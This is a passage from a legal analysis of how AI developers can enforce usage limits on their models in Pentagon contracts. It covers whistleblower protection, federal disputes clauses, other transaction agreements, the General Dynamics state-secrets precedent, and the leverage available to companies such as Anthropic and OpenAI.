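| An analyst searches Americans' messages without a court order that the law requires | Yes | Very probably |
| An analyst profiles 40,000 Ohio residents from purchased data, with a government lawyer's approval | Perhaps not | Doubtful |
| The model picks targets without human approval, and the command has followed every Pentagon rule | Probably not | Doubtful |
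| An official tells analysts to delete logs so that an inspector won't find a forbidden project | Possibly | Probably |

The engineer's best argument in the two doubtful cases is abuse of authority. Section 4701 defines this as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or with "the successful performance of a Department contract". The engineer's lawyer could argue that an official who knowingly ignores an agreed limit undermines the contract's performance. The government could answer that an official who follows legal advice in pursuing an authorized mission is not acting arbitrarily. I expect the government's argument to win unless the official hid the use or knew it was forbidden, as in the last case.

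The wording of the usage limit therefore affects the engineer's protection. OpenAI's published contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". An engineer who reported a breach of that term would usually be reporting a broken rule too. Anthropic's flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers more uses, but some of them would be legal, and an engineer who reported one of those would have a weaker claim to protection. A developer with strict limits could ask the agency to adopt them as written policy for the program. A breach would then violate agency policy, although a court might not treat an internal policy as a "rule".

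### Whether the company can stop work

If the developer's executives do learn of a breach, perhaps from a sanitized report, they may be able to terminate the contract. OpenAI wrote in its February 2026 post, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." It added that it did not expect a violation.

Federal contracts usually make it harder than private ones do for a developer to stop work over a suspected breach. The standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Disputes* (2014), requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over and to comply with the contracting officer's decisions in the meantime. GSA's terms for commercial products do the same. A contractor that refuses the contracting officer's directives during a dispute has generally abandoned or repudiated the contract, according to the law firm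 Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*. A developer that did this after accusing the agency of a breach could therefore be in breach itself.

The standard clause may let a developer stop work over a serious breach of a usage limit, as it could under a private contract. The clause applies to disputes "arising under" the contract, which lawyers usually take to mean disputes that another contract clause can resolve, and the developer could argue that such a breach falls outside this. But an alternative version also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, which would defeat that argument. The NASA FAR Supplement's *Contract clause* requires NASA's contracting officers to use the broader version whenever continued performance is vital to national security. A Pentagon contracting officer could easily decide that continued performance is vital for a model that helps run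 military operations.

An express right to terminate is safer because a company that uses it is following the contract. OpenAI may have negotiated one, but it has not published its termination or disputes terms, so its statement is hard to assess.

Under the disputes clause, the developer can file a formal claim for an interpretation of the contract as well as for money. It could describe a hypothetical case, such as a search of purchased location records for a whole city, and ask whether the limit forbids it. The contracting officer might decline to rule on a hypothetical. If the officer did answer, the developer would learn how the agency reads the limit without anyone revealing a real session, and the developer could appeal the decision.

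Terminating the contract would have ended Anthropic's support and the agency's permission to use Claude Gov, but the agency could still have run the model because Anthropic could not shut down a deployed copy. OpenAI may have more practical control because it runs its own safeguards in the cloud.

### Subcontractors and "other transaction" agreements

A developer that supplies its model through a prime contractor normally has no contract with the agency. Only a party to the contract can bring a claim under the disputes clause, so the developer would have to persuade the prime contractor to bring one on its behalf. The prime contractor must keep performing while the claim is pending, and the subcontract probably requires the developer to do the same.

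The developer's own claim would be against the prime contractor, which may have agreed to the usage limits without getting the agency to agree to them. In that case, the agency might not have broken any promise. A subcontracted developer should insist that the prime contractor include the limits in its contract with the agency, and that the subcontract let the developer stop supplying the model if the agency breaks them.

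The Pentagon often uses "other transaction" agreements to buy research and prototypes from companies that don't usually work for it. These agreements fall outside much of procurement law, including most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so a company must keep working during a dispute only if the agreement requires it. The prototype agreements that The Intercept obtained may be of this kind.

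This freedom helps a developer with bargaining power, which could negotiate a right to suspend service after a breach, a short deadline for the agency's explanation, and a neutral person to settle disagreements. A developer that forgot to negotiate these terms would have no standard clause to rely on, and it might be unclear which court could hear its case. Even negotiated terms may not last, because the standard disputes clause can return if the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon buys the finished product under an ordinary contract.

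The engineer's position could be weaker too. Section 4701 defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency" and mentions grants separately, but it does not mention other transactions, so her employer might argue that she has no protection. The developer could remove the doubt by promising its staff the same protection in the agreement.

### General Dynamics and evidence a court cannot hear

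A developer with a clear right to terminate might still have to prove the breach in court, and its evidence might be secret. The leading case on this problem is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011).

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, for a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By December 1990 they were almost two years behind schedule. The Navy terminated the contract for default in January 1991 and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted.

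The companies argued that the government had caused their failure by withholding what it knew about building stealth aircraft. To prove this, they needed information about two secret Air Force planes, the B-2 and the F-117A. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to information about both, far more access than Twitter's lawyer got. But witnesses then revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers were allowed to know, and copies of one deposition circulated widely before security officials noticed. The Air Force warned that even innocuous questions could expose secret programs, and the trial court stopped the inquiry.

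Lower courts held that the companies could not use their defense but the government could still pursue its claim. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that result. Justice Scalia wrote that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a plausible defense, neither side can get relief, and the court should leave both with the money and property they held on the day the suit began. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover another $1.2 billion they had spent. The justices sent the question of whether the government had owed them the information back to the lower courts.

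For a developer, the result could depend on when the agency pays. Suppose a developer charges $48 million a year and stops work after three months because of a breach that a court cannot examine. If the agency paid the whole fee in advance, under *General Dynamics* it could not recover the $36 million for the remaining nine months. If payment was due at the end of the year, the developer could not recover the $12 million it had earned. Scalia suggested that companies negotiate the timing and amount of payments with this risk in mind.

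The rule would not help a developer whose only evidence is classified. It applies only if both sides have enough usable evidence to get past summary judgment, and the aircraft companies had enough unclassified evidence to make a plausible case. A developer that had only what its engineer saw on a Secret network would probably have no usable evidence. The court would then have nothing to weigh against the agency's claim, and the developer might have to repay the $36 million.

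A developer would do no better by suing first. In an older case that Scalia discussed, the widows of three men killed in a test flight sought the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court held that the government could withhold it. When secret evidence is withheld this way, the trial goes on without it, which hurts the party that has to prove the claim. In a suit over a breach, that party would be the developer.

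A developer therefore benefits from contract terms whose breach it can prove with unclassified evidence. It can show a court that a quarterly compliance form never arrived or that no inspector was admitted by an agreed date, even though it cannot show what an analyst typed. If a form arrived and reported two apparent breaches, the form would be unclassified evidence. The Supreme Court called its rule an "option of last resort", so a judge should be reluctant to apply it when the parties can resolve the case with such evidence.

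### Pressure without proof

A company that cannot go to court can still put pressure on the agency. The steps below require different amounts of knowledge.

| Step | What the company needs to know | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to renew | Nothing it can prove | Lost revenue, and its cleared staff lose their access |
| Withhold new models | Whether the contract promises them | The Pentagon may exclude it or try to compel it |
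| Ask Congress to inquire | Enough unclassified facts to frame a question | A worse relationship with the agency, and perhaps no answer |
| Criticize the agency publicly | Facts it may lawfully release | Retaliation, which may take years to challenge |

Declining to renew is the simplest response, because a company needs no one's agreement and does not have to give a reason. But a developer that learned of a breach two months into a two-year agreement might have to wait another 22 months, during which the forbidden use could continue. The agency may also have replacements ready. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic at the February 2026 meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

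A developer can make its departure less threatening by helping the customer switch. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor. The offer made the company harder to portray as a saboteur, though it did not prevent the designation.

Withholding new models could be more effective, since a deployed model doesn't improve and a customer will want its successor. This gives a developer with a very good new model bargaining power. In August 2026, Judge Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive settings, months after calling the company a security risk.

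But the government may try to compel the developer to cooperate. At the same February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its services without the limits. He never did, so it is uncertain whether the law would have allowed it.

Exclusion is the more likely response. The appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though the company had only refused to change its terms. A developer that held back a promised model mid-contract would give the Pentagon a stronger case. Exclusion can also prevent a developer from working as a subcontractor. According to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon barred other contractors from using Anthropic in that role.

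Asking Congress to inquire requires less of the company, because a committee can demand classified facts that the company is not allowed to hear. The company might write an unclassified letter asking whether a command had used its model on bulk data about Americans. Separately, the engineer could give the intelligence committees her classified account, so they would know where to look. The committees could then compare what she and the company knew, which the two could not do themselves. But members might have little interest in a limit that goes beyond the law, and the company might hear only that they had looked into the matter.

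Public criticism has some legal protection, but a company that both criticizes an agency and refuses its terms may struggle to prove which one it was punished for. The two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed on that question. Even Lin's ruling left the government free to choose another vendor, as the National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes.

Other companies can make these steps easier to take. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did several technology trade groups. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer all AI developers the terms OpenAI had received. An agreement among developers to withhold models could raise antitrust problems, but each developer can separately tell Congress that it wants the same right to an explanation after a suspected breach.
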